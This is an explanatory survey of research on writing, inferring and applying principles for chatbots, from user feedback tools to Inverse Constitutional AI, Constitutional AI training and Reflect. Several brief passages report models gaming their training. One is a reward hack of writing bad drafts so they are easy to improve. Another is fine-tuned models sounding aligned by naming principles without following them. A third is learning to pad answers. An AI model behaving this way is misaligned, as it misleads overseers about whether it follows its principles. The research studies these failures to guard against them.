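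Occasionally the software made a principle too narrow. Another participant asked VacationBot to help him choose between several destinations, and it began by asking him questions. He liked this, and selected a compliment about asking for his budget. The software turned this into the principle "Ask the user their budget before providing vacation options." The chatbot had been asking good questions without any principle, but once it had this one, it asked only about budget.

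Participants also wrote principles that contradicted each other. One participant asked for dog-friendly hotels near San Francisco, got three, and told VacationBot to provide at least ten recommendations. When he later wanted it to pick one for him, it listed the merits of all of them, so he wrote that it should give only one recommendation when asked for one. After that, VacationBot alternated between the two rules.

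Each rule made sense when he wrote it, since people want a long list when browsing and an answer when deciding. The first rule only needed to be limited to browsing. Petridis and colleagues attribute such conflicts to people giving feedback one turn at a time while switching between the roles of user and designer. One participant suggested going through an entire conversation as a user, then reviewing it as a designer.

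Some participants doubted that principles were the best way to control everything. One would have preferred a slider for reply length. Another wanted to draw the conversation as a branching diagram, because her principles applied to different stages and were hard to relate to each other in a list.

### Proposed remedies and later tests

When a principle is vague, Petridis and colleagues suggest that a model ask the user clarifying questions. For example, if a user writes that the chatbot should ask follow-up questions, the model could ask which ones. It could also show short conversations that follow or break the principle. *ValiAssist* (2026), a tool for checking AI-written feedback on programming exercises, uses a similar approach as its baseline. Users describe their criteria in ordinary prose, and an assistant formalises and helps refine them over several turns. In the main tool, users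 instead demonstrate what they want.

*Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) lets users refine a model's instructions by judging concrete examples, with the outputs of the old and new instructions side by side. Comparing outputs across examples is a better check than rewinding one conversation, because a change that fixes one example may spoil another. Participants valued the comparison and found it helpful when the AI suggested reasons for a judgement that they, like the man with the pizzerias, had trouble putting into words.

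Petridis and colleagues also propose that a model compare principles in pairs and flag contradictions. A list of n principles has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a list of 30 has 435. If that list has already passed the check, adding a new principle requires only 30 more comparisons.

Semantic Commit, a tool by Vaithilingam and colleagues, narrows the search further. It links the items on a list by the people, things and ideas they mention, then uses these links to find the items most relevant to a change. A model classifies each of these as a direct conflict, an ambiguous case or no conflict. For example, if a designer moves a game from Mars to Venus, the software first checks whether the rest of the game should change too, then flags the sandstorms because Venus doesn't have any. Searching only for the word "Mars" would not show why the sandstorms are a problem.

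On four test lists, Semantic Commit found 1.6 times as large a share of the real conflicts as a model given the whole list at once. It also raised more false alarms, which Vaithilingam and colleagues accepted because a user can dismiss a false alarm but may never learn of a missed conflict.

They then had 12 people add new information to two lists of 30 items, using Semantic Commit for one and ChatGPT's document editor, Canvas, for the other. One list was the design of the Mars game, and the other contained memories about a user who wanted financial advice. Half of the participants always checked for conflicts before they let the software change anything. Participants took longer with Semantic Commit, on average 5 minutes 41 seconds compared with 4 minutes 7 seconds, but most felt more in control, and they didn't report a significantly different workload.

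In 18 cases, Canvas found no conflict, although each change conflicted with something on the list. Participants accepted the result without further checks in nine of these cases. With Semantic Commit, too, five participants skipped parts of the list that it hadn't flagged. A conflict checker can therefore make people less likely to notice the conflicts it misses.

This partly supports the remedy. People liked being able to check for conflicts, and the software found more of them than simpler methods did. But the study didn't test whether an assistant behaves better after the user repairs its list. Vaithilingam and colleagues leave that for future work.

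### Counsellors and simulated patients

In *Roleplay-doh*, Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024) had people with expertise that the model lacked give it feedback through kudos, critique and rewrite. The 25 participants, who had experience in counselling and mental health support, created simulated patients for beginners to practise on, each based on a difficult case from their own past. Without principles, GPT-4 played patients who were too articulate and cooperative. One counsellor remarked that real patients seldom say they feel hopeless, but show it in how they speak.

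The counsellors' feedback produced 123 principles, such as responding to encouragement with hesitation. The counsellors had to edit 11.4% of these by hand. Many wanted the patient to give short, guarded answers, while others wanted rambling ones. Some wanted the patient to ask for advice, and a few wanted a patient who only shares feelings. The counsellors were describing different people, so these differences aren't mistakes, but merging everyone's principles into one list would probably produce a patient unlike any of the people they described.

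Louie and colleagues also obtained the outside ratings that ConstitutionMaker lacks. Each counsellor first talked to a patient that followed only a written scenario, and then developed a second version with principles. On a seven-point scale, they rated the first version's authenticity at 5.24 and the second 0.80 points higher. The researchers then showed transcripts to five of the counsellors without telling them which version had principles. These judges also preferred the second version, but by only 0.31 points.

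The difference may partly reflect the creators' fondness for their own work, but they also knew the original patient and could recognise a likeness that the judges couldn't. The judges disagreed considerably about which version was better. One found a patient guided by principles robotic, although its creator thought it talked like a real person. These ratings measure realism, not how well the patient followed the principles. In a pilot test, about 20% of GPT-4's responses fell short on the principles or on ordinary conversational manners, so Louie and colleagues added a step that checks and revises each response.

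Their study also revealed a problem that ConstitutionMaker's design shares. One counsellor gave feedback, but the patient kept responding in the same way. When he repeated the feedback, the tool produced another principle nearly identical to the first, and still nothing changed. The software turns every critique into a new principle and has no way to detect when a critique means an existing principle is badly worded or isn't working. Louie and colleagues suggest merging overlapping principles, but a merged principle might still have no effect if the model isn't following it.

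### Rules from old conversations

Software can also derive rules without extra work from the user. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) gives a model a user's request, the original answer and the user's later messages. The model infers whether the user was satisfied and extracts rules that would have helped it answer better. This method can draw on far more conversations than a tool that people have to open. But the model works from a log, so users can't correct a rule that misinterprets their feedback, which ConstitutionMaker allowed them to do.

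Real critiques seem worth collecting in this way. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares answers that a model revised using the user's feedback with answers it revised using only the conversation. It concludes that users notice problems the model misses. It also uses a model to judge whether simulated feedback is useful in general or only reflects personal taste. This distinction matters if a rule from one person's log will affect other users. "Ask about allergies before planning meals" would suit nearly everyone, but "never recommend mushrooms" should apply only to the person who said it.

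Inferring principles from a dataset of many people's judgements is a different task, because the software looks for patterns across people instead of interpreting one person's objection.

### Correcting a companion

Most people who object to a chatbot's behaviour have no tool for turning the objection into a principle. Fan, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *User-Driven Value Alignment*, studied how people manage with AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or romantic partner. They analysed 77 social media posts complaining of discriminatory remarks, most often misogynistic ones, and interviewed 20 experienced users who had tried to correct a companion. They found seven strategies:

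- deleting part of the conversation, generating a new reply or rewriting it
- giving a reply a low rating
- reasoning with the companion
- persuading it gently
- expressing anger
- changing the description of its character
- stepping outside the role-play to give it an instruction

Users' choices seemed to depend partly on how they thought of the companion. Some saw it as a machine with faulty training data and used the technical controls. All 20 users sometimes compared it to a baby that bad influences could corrupt, which suggests teaching it. Eleven thought of it as an actor whose prejudices belonged to the role, which suggests changing the role.

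Several of these fixes didn't last. One participant said deleting a remark helped only until the next one. Stepping outside the role-play usually produced a quick apology, but another participant thought the character's underlying bias remained. Participants had more faith in patient teaching, though one argued with a companion for hours, changed nothing and ended up exhausted. These are users' impressions, and Fan and colleagues didn't test which strategies work.

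Changing the character description comes closest to writing a principle. One participant added to the description that the character respects women and is polite, and reported fewer discriminatory remarks. Another warned that earlier conversations could still influence the companion. Deleting those conversations would remove the influence, but several users were unwilling to do this because they would lose memories they shared with the companion.

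Fan and colleagues worry that relying on such repairs would let companies avoid responsibility for bias and leave the work of fixing it to the people it hurts. The repairs also don't necessarily help anyone else. One participant had made a companion gentler through many conversations but said it would still make discriminatory remarks to them if they used a new account.

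## Inferring principles from many judgements

The designers who used ConstitutionMaker could explain what they disliked about a reply, or at least recognise a good explanation. Much of the feedback that companies collect includes no explanation. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the dataset records only the choice.

Suppose people chose the longer response in most of these pairs. They may have wanted more detail, or the longer responses may have contained fewer mistakes. A model trained on these choices will learn some lesson from them, but no one can object to it because it hasn't been written down.

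### From choices back to principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat this as a problem of compression. Constitutional AI starts with written principles and has a model judge responses by them. The inverse problem starts with the judgements and looks for a short list of principles that would let a model reproduce them. Formally, the goal is to find the constitution c that maximises

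agreement(p₀, p_M(c)), where c has at most n principles

p₀ stands for people's original choices and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes when it follows c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of choices match. The limit n keeps the list readable and rules out the useless solution of writing a separate principle for every pair.

The method works as follows:

1. A model looks at one pair and the person's choice, and proposes several principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
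2. Software groups principles with similar meanings and keeps one from each group at random, which removes most duplicates.
3. A model tests the remaining principles on all the pairs. For each pair, it states which response a principle favours, or that the principle isn't relevant.
4. Software discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the best few, usually five.
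5. A model receives the finished list and chooses a response in each pair. The more often it matches the people's choices, the better the list.

Findeis and colleagues tested this method on choices they generated from known rules and on human choices from AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each judged by four people. They also reversed some choices to see whether the method could find principles that the model would normally reject.

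| Choices to reproduce | Model without principles | Model with inferred principles |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite responses | 100% | 92% |
| The same, reversed | 0% | 84% |
| Human choices from AlpacaEval | 73% | 68% |
| The same, reversed | 27% | 66% |

The first three rows show GPT-3.5-Turbo's results on the same 30 pairs used to infer the principles. The last two show GPT-4o's results on 65 pairs, using principles inferred from a different 65, so they are the better test.

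The inferred principles helped most when people's choices went against the model's own judgement. When the two already agreed, the model did slightly worse with the list, presumably because five short principles leave out considerations it would otherwise have used. On reversed human choices, the model scored 66% with the principles, while flipping all of GPT-4o's unaided answers would have scored 72%. But flipping them requires knowing beforehand that the choices were reversed, and the method inferred this from 65 examples.

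The method's performance depends mostly on the testing in steps 3 and 4. When Findeis and colleagues replaced these steps with a random selection of principles, the score on the reversed human choices fell from 66% to 41%. A model can generate a reason for almost any choice, so a proposed principle is of little use until somebody has checked it against other choices.

### What the principles reveal about a dataset

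The testing step can also reveal biases. Findeis and colleagues tested suspicious principles on more than 13,000 pairs from AlpacaEval; Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' responses; and PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics with people from many backgrounds.

A principle that favoured overly long responses was relevant to about 97% of the pairs from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and correctly predicted the choice in 57% to 58% of them. A principle that favoured numbered lists was relevant to only 12% of the AlpacaEval pairs, but correctly predicted the choice in 73% of those. A principle that favoured neutrality over providing information was correct 58% of the time on PRISM but only 41% on Chatbot Arena, so a company's choice between these two datasets for training would affect how its model treats neutrality.

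The method could in theory also produce a constitution for a single user from their past choices. Findeis and colleagues tried this with two visitors to Chatbot Arena, and each person's principles predicted that person's choices better than the other's did. But one visitor had made only nine choices, and GPT-4o matched eight of them without any principles. With principles it averaged 94%, an improvement of half a choice. The principles were also tested on the same nine choices they came from, so this is very weak evidence for personal constitutions.

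Another weakness of the method is that it writes each principle from a single pair. In *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, Henneking and Beger (2025) found that it had proposed "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. They asked the model for more general principles and kept the most central principle from each group instead of a random one. In a second version, they first grouped pairs whose responses differed in similar ways, then showed the model three pairs at a time.

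The second version raised the share of choices that the model could reproduce from 71.2% to 76.2% on pairs in which one response was clearly better. On ordinary judgements of harmlessness, where the responses often differed only slightly, the share rose only from 60.65% to 60.75%. Better prompts can't recover a reason when the choices contain almost no evidence of it.

### A list of principles is not yet a decision rule

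Reproducing a choice from several principles requires combining them, a step that is easy to overlook when a language model does everything. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, separate three roles. The discoverer proposes principles. The annotator applies each principle to each pair of responses and records a vote for A, B or "not applicable". The executor turns the principles into a single choice. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is a language model that reads the whole list of principles and answers A or B, without showing how it weighed them against each other.

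Two measures describe a single principle P. Let yᵢ be the response the person chose in pair i, and vᵢ the vote the annotator recorded for P.

coverage(P) = (number of pairs where vᵢ is A or B) ÷ (number of pairs)

accuracy(P) = (number of pairs where vᵢ = yᵢ) ÷ (number of pairs where vᵢ is A or B)

For example, if a principle about numbered lists applies to 20 of 100 pairs and is correct on 15 of those, its coverage is 20% and its accuracy is 75%.

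Two more measures describe executors. Let ŷᵢ(E) be the choice that executor E makes on pair i, and let 1[…] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Over n pairs,

reconstruction accuracy(E) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(E) = yᵢ]

inter-executor agreement(E, E′) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ(E) = ŷᵢ(E′)]

The first compares an executor with people and the second compares two executors with each other.

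Suppose a user asks a cooking assistant whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat. Response A is "No, throw it away." Response B explains in a friendly tone how bacteria survive cooking and multiply at room temperature, then suggests not eating the rice. A constitution inferred from earlier choices contains three principles, which vote as follows.

| Principle | Accuracy on earlier choices | Vote |
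|---|---|---|
| Select the response that answers most directly | 72% | A |
| Select the response that gives reasons | 61% | B |
| Select the friendlier response | 58% | B |

A majority vote picks B by two to one. Another reasonable executor prioritises the most accurate principle that applies and picks A. Both have followed the same three principles, and the list has no rule for deciding which of them is right.

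Weighting the votes doesn't avoid the problem. If the principles' errors were independent, the odds in favour of A would be 72/28, or about 2.6, and the odds in favour of B would be (61/39) × (58/42), or about 2.2, so A would win narrowly. If the friendliness principle had been 64% accurate, B would have won. A language model might also pick A for a reason that isn't on the list, that advice about food poisoning should be firm.

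A list of principles is therefore not a complete decision rule, because the executor still has to decide what to do when principles conflict. This is just as true of principles that people wrote themselves, such as VacationBot's contradictory rules about how many recommendations to give.

### How much the executor matters

To measure this, Clifford and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena with six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. Each of the 18 combinations of dataset and model produced a constitution of up to 30 principles. They then gave the same principles to different executors and averaged the results on unseen pairs.

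The LLM judge agreed with the majority vote on 73.4% of the pairs. Random guessing would give 50% agreement, so the judge achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance.

The judge matched people's choices on 64.5% of the pairs and the majority vote on 60.7%. Although these scores are close, the two methods disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. Each pair has only two possible answers, so exactly one method matched the person whenever they disagreed. This was the judge on about 15% of all pairs and the majority vote on about 11%.

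Some of that advantage probably comes from the judge itself and not from the principles, as Clifford and colleagues argue. A majority vote has to count a vague or silly principle like any other, but an LLM judge can ignore it, reinterpret it or fall back on its own idea of a good response. The earlier results from Findeis and colleagues support this, since GPT-4o matched 73% of AlpacaEval's human choices with no principles. A high score from an LLM judge on ordinary choices therefore doesn't establish that the constitution explains those choices.

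Models also disagree about what a single principle means. Clifford and colleagues sampled ten principles from each model's list and had all six models apply them. On average, two models agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a principle applied. When both thought that it did, they agreed 72.2% of the time on which response it favoured. When the same model repeated the task, these figures were 87.0% and 80.5%. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% instead of 72.2%, but its detailed results assign the higher figure to improved principles.)

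Changing the model lowers agreement by about eight percentage points, while a single model already disagrees with itself on nearly a fifth of its votes. Much of the difference between models seems to come from the weaker ones. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 agreed with one another on 78% to 80% of votes, almost as often as a model agreed with itself. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest, agreed with each of the others on only 65% to 67%. A developer who writes principles with a large model and then runs a cheaper one can expect some of the principles to change in meaning.

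### Improving the principles

The original method produces many principles that rarely apply. In one of the 18 combinations, AlpacaEval with DeepSeek v3.1, the median principle applied to 0.4% of the 520 training pairs, or about two pairs, and was 100% accurate on them. On new pairs, median accuracy fell to 60%. Selecting principles by their performance on the training pairs favours those that were right by chance on a few pairs.

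Clifford and colleagues therefore added a refinement procedure, which they call ICAI+:

1. Set aside up to 100 labelled pairs, and have the discoverer propose a batch of principles.
2. Apply each principle to these pairs one after another. In most runs, the software discards a principle if it has applied to fewer than 2% of the pairs after the first 50, or if its accuracy is below 55% once it has cast a handful of votes.
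3. If a principle's accuracy is between 55% and 65%, show the discoverer some pairs on which it voted correctly and some on which it failed, and ask for a more precise version. The new version goes back into the batch for testing.
4. Keep the principles that survive, and repeat until there are 50.

Rewriting mostly adds exceptions. For example, an original principle might favour bullet points, while a refined one favours concrete details about a product's features unless the prompt asks for brevity. Refined principles also applied to far more pairs. In a separate test, principles that had been rewritten did better than those that had only been filtered, so the gain doesn't come only from removing bad principles.

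The table gives the averages on unseen pairs. A decision tree checks one principle's vote, and the result determines what it checks next. The "many trees" executor combines many small trees.

| Executor | Matches people, original principles | Matches people, refined principles | Agrees with LLM judge, original | Agrees with LLM judge, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
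| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Most accurate principle first | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Many trees | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| One decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

Refinement raised the judge's reconstruction accuracy by only one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The principles' coverage and accuracy had improved much more, so these measures are poor predictors of how well a whole list will work, since thirty good principles may all mean nearly the same thing.

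The more useful result is that, after refinement, majority voting was almost as accurate as the judge. Anyone can recount a majority vote and see which principles decided it, so developers can now audit decisions without giving up much accuracy. The two executors still disagree on more than a fifth of the pairs, though, and refinement did little to improve agreement between models, partly because of the exceptions it added. One refined principle favours complete information "unless excessive detail obscures accuracy", and each model has to decide when detail becomes excessive.

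A single decision tree is easy to audit only if it is small, and a small tree lets a few principles decide nearly everything. To reproduce a majority vote, a tree can output A only after checking that more than half of the principles vote for A, so each of its endpoints covers few of the possible combinations of votes. Clifford and colleagues prove that with an odd number d of principles, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce every majority decision. For 29 principles that is 16,384 endpoints, too many for anyone to read, whereas a tree that follows the most accurate principle first needs only 59.

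Clifford and colleagues suggest using disagreement between executors as a warning that the constitution hasn't settled a case. If the judge and the majority vote give different answers about the leftover rice, a person can decide the case and reword the principles before anyone trains a model on them.

### Learning from reasons, edits and different kinds of input

A choice can also mislead regardless of what the executor does with it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which annotators also wrote down why they preferred a response. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response says that it doesn't speak that language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other, longer response asks what the two words mean. The annotator chose the longer one and wrote that the shorter one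 sounded snarky and dismissive. From the choice alone, one might have concluded that they like thorough answers.

Bell and colleagues' method, Grounded Constitutional AI, uses such reasons. A model rewrites each one as a general principle, software groups similar principles, and a model summarises the central ones in each group. The software then keeps the summaries that best predict people's choices. These summaries make up half of the constitution.

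The other half comes from a survey in which the PRISM participants described how AI should behave in general. Bell and colleagues include it because people comparing two polite responses rarely have reason to mention violence or privacy. The survey answers don't include choices to predict, so the software selects the groups whose members are most alike, treating similarity as a rough sign of consensus.

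They compared a grounded ten-principle constitution, made in this way, with one from Inverse Constitutional AI. Of 51 participants, 41 preferred the grounded constitution for their own use, and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. Forty-three thought it had the better moral grounding, and two thought the other did.

The comparison does not show that the reasons helped, because it changes more than one thing at once. Every principle in the rival constitution concerned helpfulness or style, such as "Provide a detailed, well-explained answer." The grounded constitution also included principles about avoiding false or harmful information and acting without bias. Everyone who explained their preference in terms of safety, ethics or fairness chose the grounded constitution. These themes appear far more often in the general survey than in the HelpSteer2 reasons, so the survey alone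 might have produced most of the effect.

When another 50 people rated individual principles from both lists, they had no clear preference, and the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI scored slightly higher on fairness. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people who see only one sensible principle, such as one about clear paragraphs, can't tell that the rest of the list omits safety.

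Bell and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, one on each constitution. The two models performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge and social bias. On 100 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of the responses from the model with the grounded constitution and 37% of those from the other. The difference is large, but the researchers judged the responses themselves, and the comparison again does not separate reasons from general values.

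If annotators haven't written down their reasons, a model can invent some. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar et al., 2026) stages a debate between personas to collect competing reasons for each choice before deriving principles. This should produce a wider range of candidate principles, but the reasons are only guesses at what the annotator thought.

An edit is more informative than a choice, because it shows what the person wanted instead. Suppose a user deletes the opening pleasantries from every email that a writing assistant drafts. The assistant could infer that they prefer to get straight to the point and leave the pleasantries out of the next email. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao and colleagues (2024) propose a framework for this, PRELUDE, and an algorithm, CIPHER, that infers the preferences behind a user's edits and applies them to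 later drafts. Unlike ConstitutionMaker's rewrite button, CIPHER uses edits that people would have made anyway.

CIPHER did better than the alternatives on two tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user in both. Real people also edit because a date is wrong or because they have changed their minds, so their edits are probably harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

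Even correct principles may not suit every input. Someone who wants blunt emails may want a gentle letter of condolence. *ConstitutionalExperts* (Petridis, Wedin and colleagues, 2024) groups the training data by meaning and learns a separate set of principles for each group. It then handles each new input with the set for its group. It also improves a set by editing one principle at a time instead of rewriting the entire prompt.

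On six benchmark datasets, this beat other methods of optimising prompts by 10.9% on F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and misses. Choosing a prompt by region improved the other methods too, so the benefit doesn't depend on using principles. Choosing by region also partly addresses the executor problem, since two principles can't conflict if they never apply to the same input. Within one set, however, the model still determines how the principles combine. Unlike many questions of preference, the benchmarks also have fixed correct answers.

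### Do inferred principles explain anything?

An obvious objection is that the principles rationalise people's choices without explaining them. The discoverer has to produce a reason for every choice it is given, and its reasons would be just as fluent if the person had chosen at random.

Findeis and colleagues concede much of this. Their method finds principles that correlate with people's choices, but it can't show that anyone used them. Two very different lists of principles can fit the same data about equally well, though they can hardly both be the reason people chose as they did. Clifford and colleagues found a case in PRISM where DeepSeek v3.1 produced principles about understanding the user's concerns and staying in character, while GPT-4o-mini produced principles about inviting the user to elaborate and giving practical advice on cash flow. On unseen pairs, the two lists reproduced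 65.7% and 66.0% of people's choices.

Testing on unseen pairs answers part of the objection. A principle made up to explain one coin toss won't predict the next, so principles that keep predicting new choices reflect some real pattern. But that pattern may only correlate with the true reason for the choices. If accurate answers tend to be long, "select the longer response" will predict the choices of people who care only about accuracy. To identify the true reason, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by padding an answer without adding information and asking people to choose again.

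A principle can be worth knowing about even if no annotator followed it. In three of six runs on AlpacaEval's human choices, Findeis and colleagues got a constitution with a principle favouring wordy or redundant responses. The annotators probably never intended to reward padding, but a model trained on their choices has no information about their intentions and may learn to pad its answers. A developer who sees the principle can remove some of the pairs that support it or collect new ones. Finding no such principle is weak evidence that the dataset is clean, because the method mostly finds common patterns and can easily miss a prejudice that affects a few pairs.

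This reply works for auditing a dataset, but not for claims about people. Findeis and colleagues also inferred principles for PRISM participants from one part of the world who had ranked Mistral-7B unusually highly, and the results suggested that this group likes concise answers. The principles came from 30 pairs, with no separate pairs to test them on. Findeis and colleagues warn that when several explanations fit, someone could pick the one that confirms a prejudice about the group.

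A personal constitution can be checked more directly by showing the principles to the person. The annotator who disliked the snarky reply could have crossed out "prefers detailed answers" in a few seconds. Bell and colleagues want a similar check for groups. They regard their method's output as a list of candidate principles, and they think the people it is supposed to represent should discuss and ratify it before anyone trains a model on it.

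## How written principles take effect and persist

Even after people have discussed, reworded and ratified a principle, it doesn't change the model's behaviour until somebody puts the text to use. There are four main ways to do this. Suppose the user who never wants to pay for work travel themselves has settled on the wording "Don't charge my personal card for work travel".

The simplest way to make a written principle take effect is to put it in the prompt. The application adds the principle to the text the model reads before each request, as Claude Code does with its file of lasting instructions. The model then reads every principle each time, including the many that don't apply.

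With retrieval from memory, the rules are stored outside the prompt. Software compares each new request with the stored rules and adds only those that seem related to the prompt. This keeps the prompt short, but a rule about work travel won't reach the model if the user writes "get me to the Denver meeting" and the search doesn't connect the two.

In critique and revision, the model drafts an answer, checks it against the principles and rewrites it before the user sees it. A booking agent has to do this check before it makes a payment, because revising the confirmation message won't refund the charge.

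Fine-tuning on answers that follow the rule builds it into the model, which then no longer needs the rule in front of it.

| Route | Who can use it | When it takes effect | How to undo it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Anyone who can edit the instructions | At the next message | Delete the text | The model overlooks the rule or applies it where it doesn't belong |
| Retrieval from memory | Users and developers of a product with memory | At the next request that matches | Delete the entry | The search misses the rule or finds an outdated one |
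| Critique and revision | Mostly developers | In the same answer, after a delay | Switch off the check | The model misses a violation or spoils a good draft |
| Fine-tuning | Model makers, and developers with access to training | After a training run | Restore the earlier model or train again | The change spreads to other contexts |

Users mostly have access to the first two routes. Both put the rule into the text the model reads, so they rely on the model to keep following it as the conversation grows. A later section discusses this.

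### Constitutional AI and the training route

Researchers at Anthropic described the best-known way of training a model on written principles in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to make a model harmless without asking people to label harmful outputs. The first stage works by self-revision:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt that invites a harmful response, such as a request for help reading a partner's messages in secret.
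2. The model criticises its own answer according to a principle in the constitution. Here it might note that the answer helps someone invade another person's privacy.
3. It rewrites the answer in light of the critique.
4. The researchers fine-tune a pretrained model on the final revised answers.

The second stage resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a model doing part of the human raters' job:

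1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt.
2. A model chooses the one that fits the principles better.
3. The researchers mix these choices with human judgements of helpfulness, and train a preference model to predict both.
4. The preference model then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

People still judge helpfulness, and AI feedback replaces their judgements only for harmlessness. Anthropic used this method to train the two models it compared in its experiment with a public constitution.

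The trained model no longer needs the constitution in its prompt, which reduces the computation needed to run it. But amending the model is hard, because developers can't delete a sentence whose influence is spread across the parameters along with everything else the model has learned. The procedure also uses one randomly chosen principle at a time, so the model gets little direct training in weighing principles that conflict.

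Model makers have since given the written document a larger role in training. In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about requests with the relevant safety rules in its prompt. OpenAI then trains the model on that reasoning with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learns to recall and apply them by itself. Anthropic says that Claude uses the January 2026 constitution to generate much of its training material, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant and rankings of possible responses.

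### Applying principles while answering

A hospital or school that wants its own principles can seldom afford to retrain a model each time it revises them. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) moves the critique and revision from training to when the model answers. The method requires a list of principles and a model that follows instructions, but no training data.

In one example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family. The four principles require balance between cultural perspectives, clear limits on the AI's role, clarifying questions where context is missing, and concise answers. The model drafts an answer with these principles in its prompt, then rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each. If any score is below 3, the model revises the draft; otherwise the user receives it unchanged. This draft scores 2 for balance and at least 3 on the rest, so the model writes a critique,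 noting that the draft ignores how attitudes to guns differ between communities, and adds a passage about this.

The revised answer is noticeably longer than the draft, although one of the principles is brevity. Someone who only wanted to know where to buy a gun might also have preferred the draft. Reflect is meant to make answers follow the listed principles, so a poor list will lead to poor answers more reliably.

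Bell and colleagues tested Reflect on 500 prompts from each of two datasets designed to provoke bad behaviour. They wrote a constitution for each dataset, one with 12 principles and the other with 10. They chose principles that model makers were unlikely to have trained for, such as including a historical parallel from a non-Western context. GPT-4.1 judged every answer against every principle, and the table gives the percentage of these checks in which it found a violation.

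| Model | 12 principles, prompt only | 12 principles, Reflect | 10 principles, prompt only | 10 principles, Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

With the 12 principles only in its prompt, Claude Haiku 3.5 violated an average of between five and six of them per answer. Reflect reduced this to between one and two. The other two models violated far fewer of these principles to begin with, and most of their improvement doesn't show in average scores. GPT-4.1-mini's average score rose only from 4.55 to 4.65 out of 5, while its violations fell by more than half.

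The judge agreed with 50 human raters on what counts as a violation about as often as the raters agreed with one another. But Bell and colleagues suspect that it favours answers that mention each principle explicitly. Answers revised after a critique of named principles may well do that, so the judge may favour revised answers for this reason.

Reflect also takes time and money. With the 12 principles, GPT-4.1-mini used about five times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as with a prompt alone. With a constitution of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it used 3.7 times as many, even though it already followed those principles almost perfectly. An adaptation of an older method, Self-Refine, used almost twice as many tokens as Reflect on the 12 principles. Bell and colleagues describe the two methods' violation rates as comparable, but Self-Refine's was 1.8% and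 Reflect's was 3.5%, so a developer who most wants to prevent rare violations might pay more for Self-Refine.

Each revision can also serve as a training example. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on 1,664 answers revised by Reflect. The model's average score on the 12 principles, with no constitution in its prompt, rose from 1.68 to 4.60. Training it instead to prefer each revision over its draft raised the score only to 1.70.

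This seems to offer a convenient way to make a change permanent after trying it in the prompt, but running Reflect on the fine-tuned models could give worse results than running it on the ordinary one. Bell and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned to sound aligned, for example by naming the principles, so their drafts passed the self-evaluation without actually following them.

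### Training a model to use new principles

Reflect depends on how well the model can already criticise itself. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained that ability directly in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*. Each training prompt came with a different random selection from a pool of 125 principles, so memorising one constitution wouldn't help.

The models first learned the format of draft, critique and final answer from examples mostly written by GPT-4.1. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them when an LLM judge preferred the final answer to the draft. A model could exploit this reward by writing bad drafts that are easy to improve. The judge therefore also compared each draft with what the model would have written before training, and the model lost reward if the draft was worse.

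The researchers trained five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on principles left out of training. An LLM judge preferred their answers to those from an ordinary system prompt in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, and to those from prompted reflection in 66.8% to 86.9%. The trained models also did better on medical and financial principles, which the training hadn't covered. They used fewer tokens than prompted reflection because the whole process takes place in one response.

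This combines two of the routes. A model maker or developer trains the general skill once, and anyone who can edit the prompt can then change the principles. But users of a commercial chatbot can't do that initial training themselves. Win rates also measure only which of two answers the judge rated higher, and both may violate the same principle. However, Bell and colleagues report fewer serious violations in a separate analysis.

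### General and specific principles

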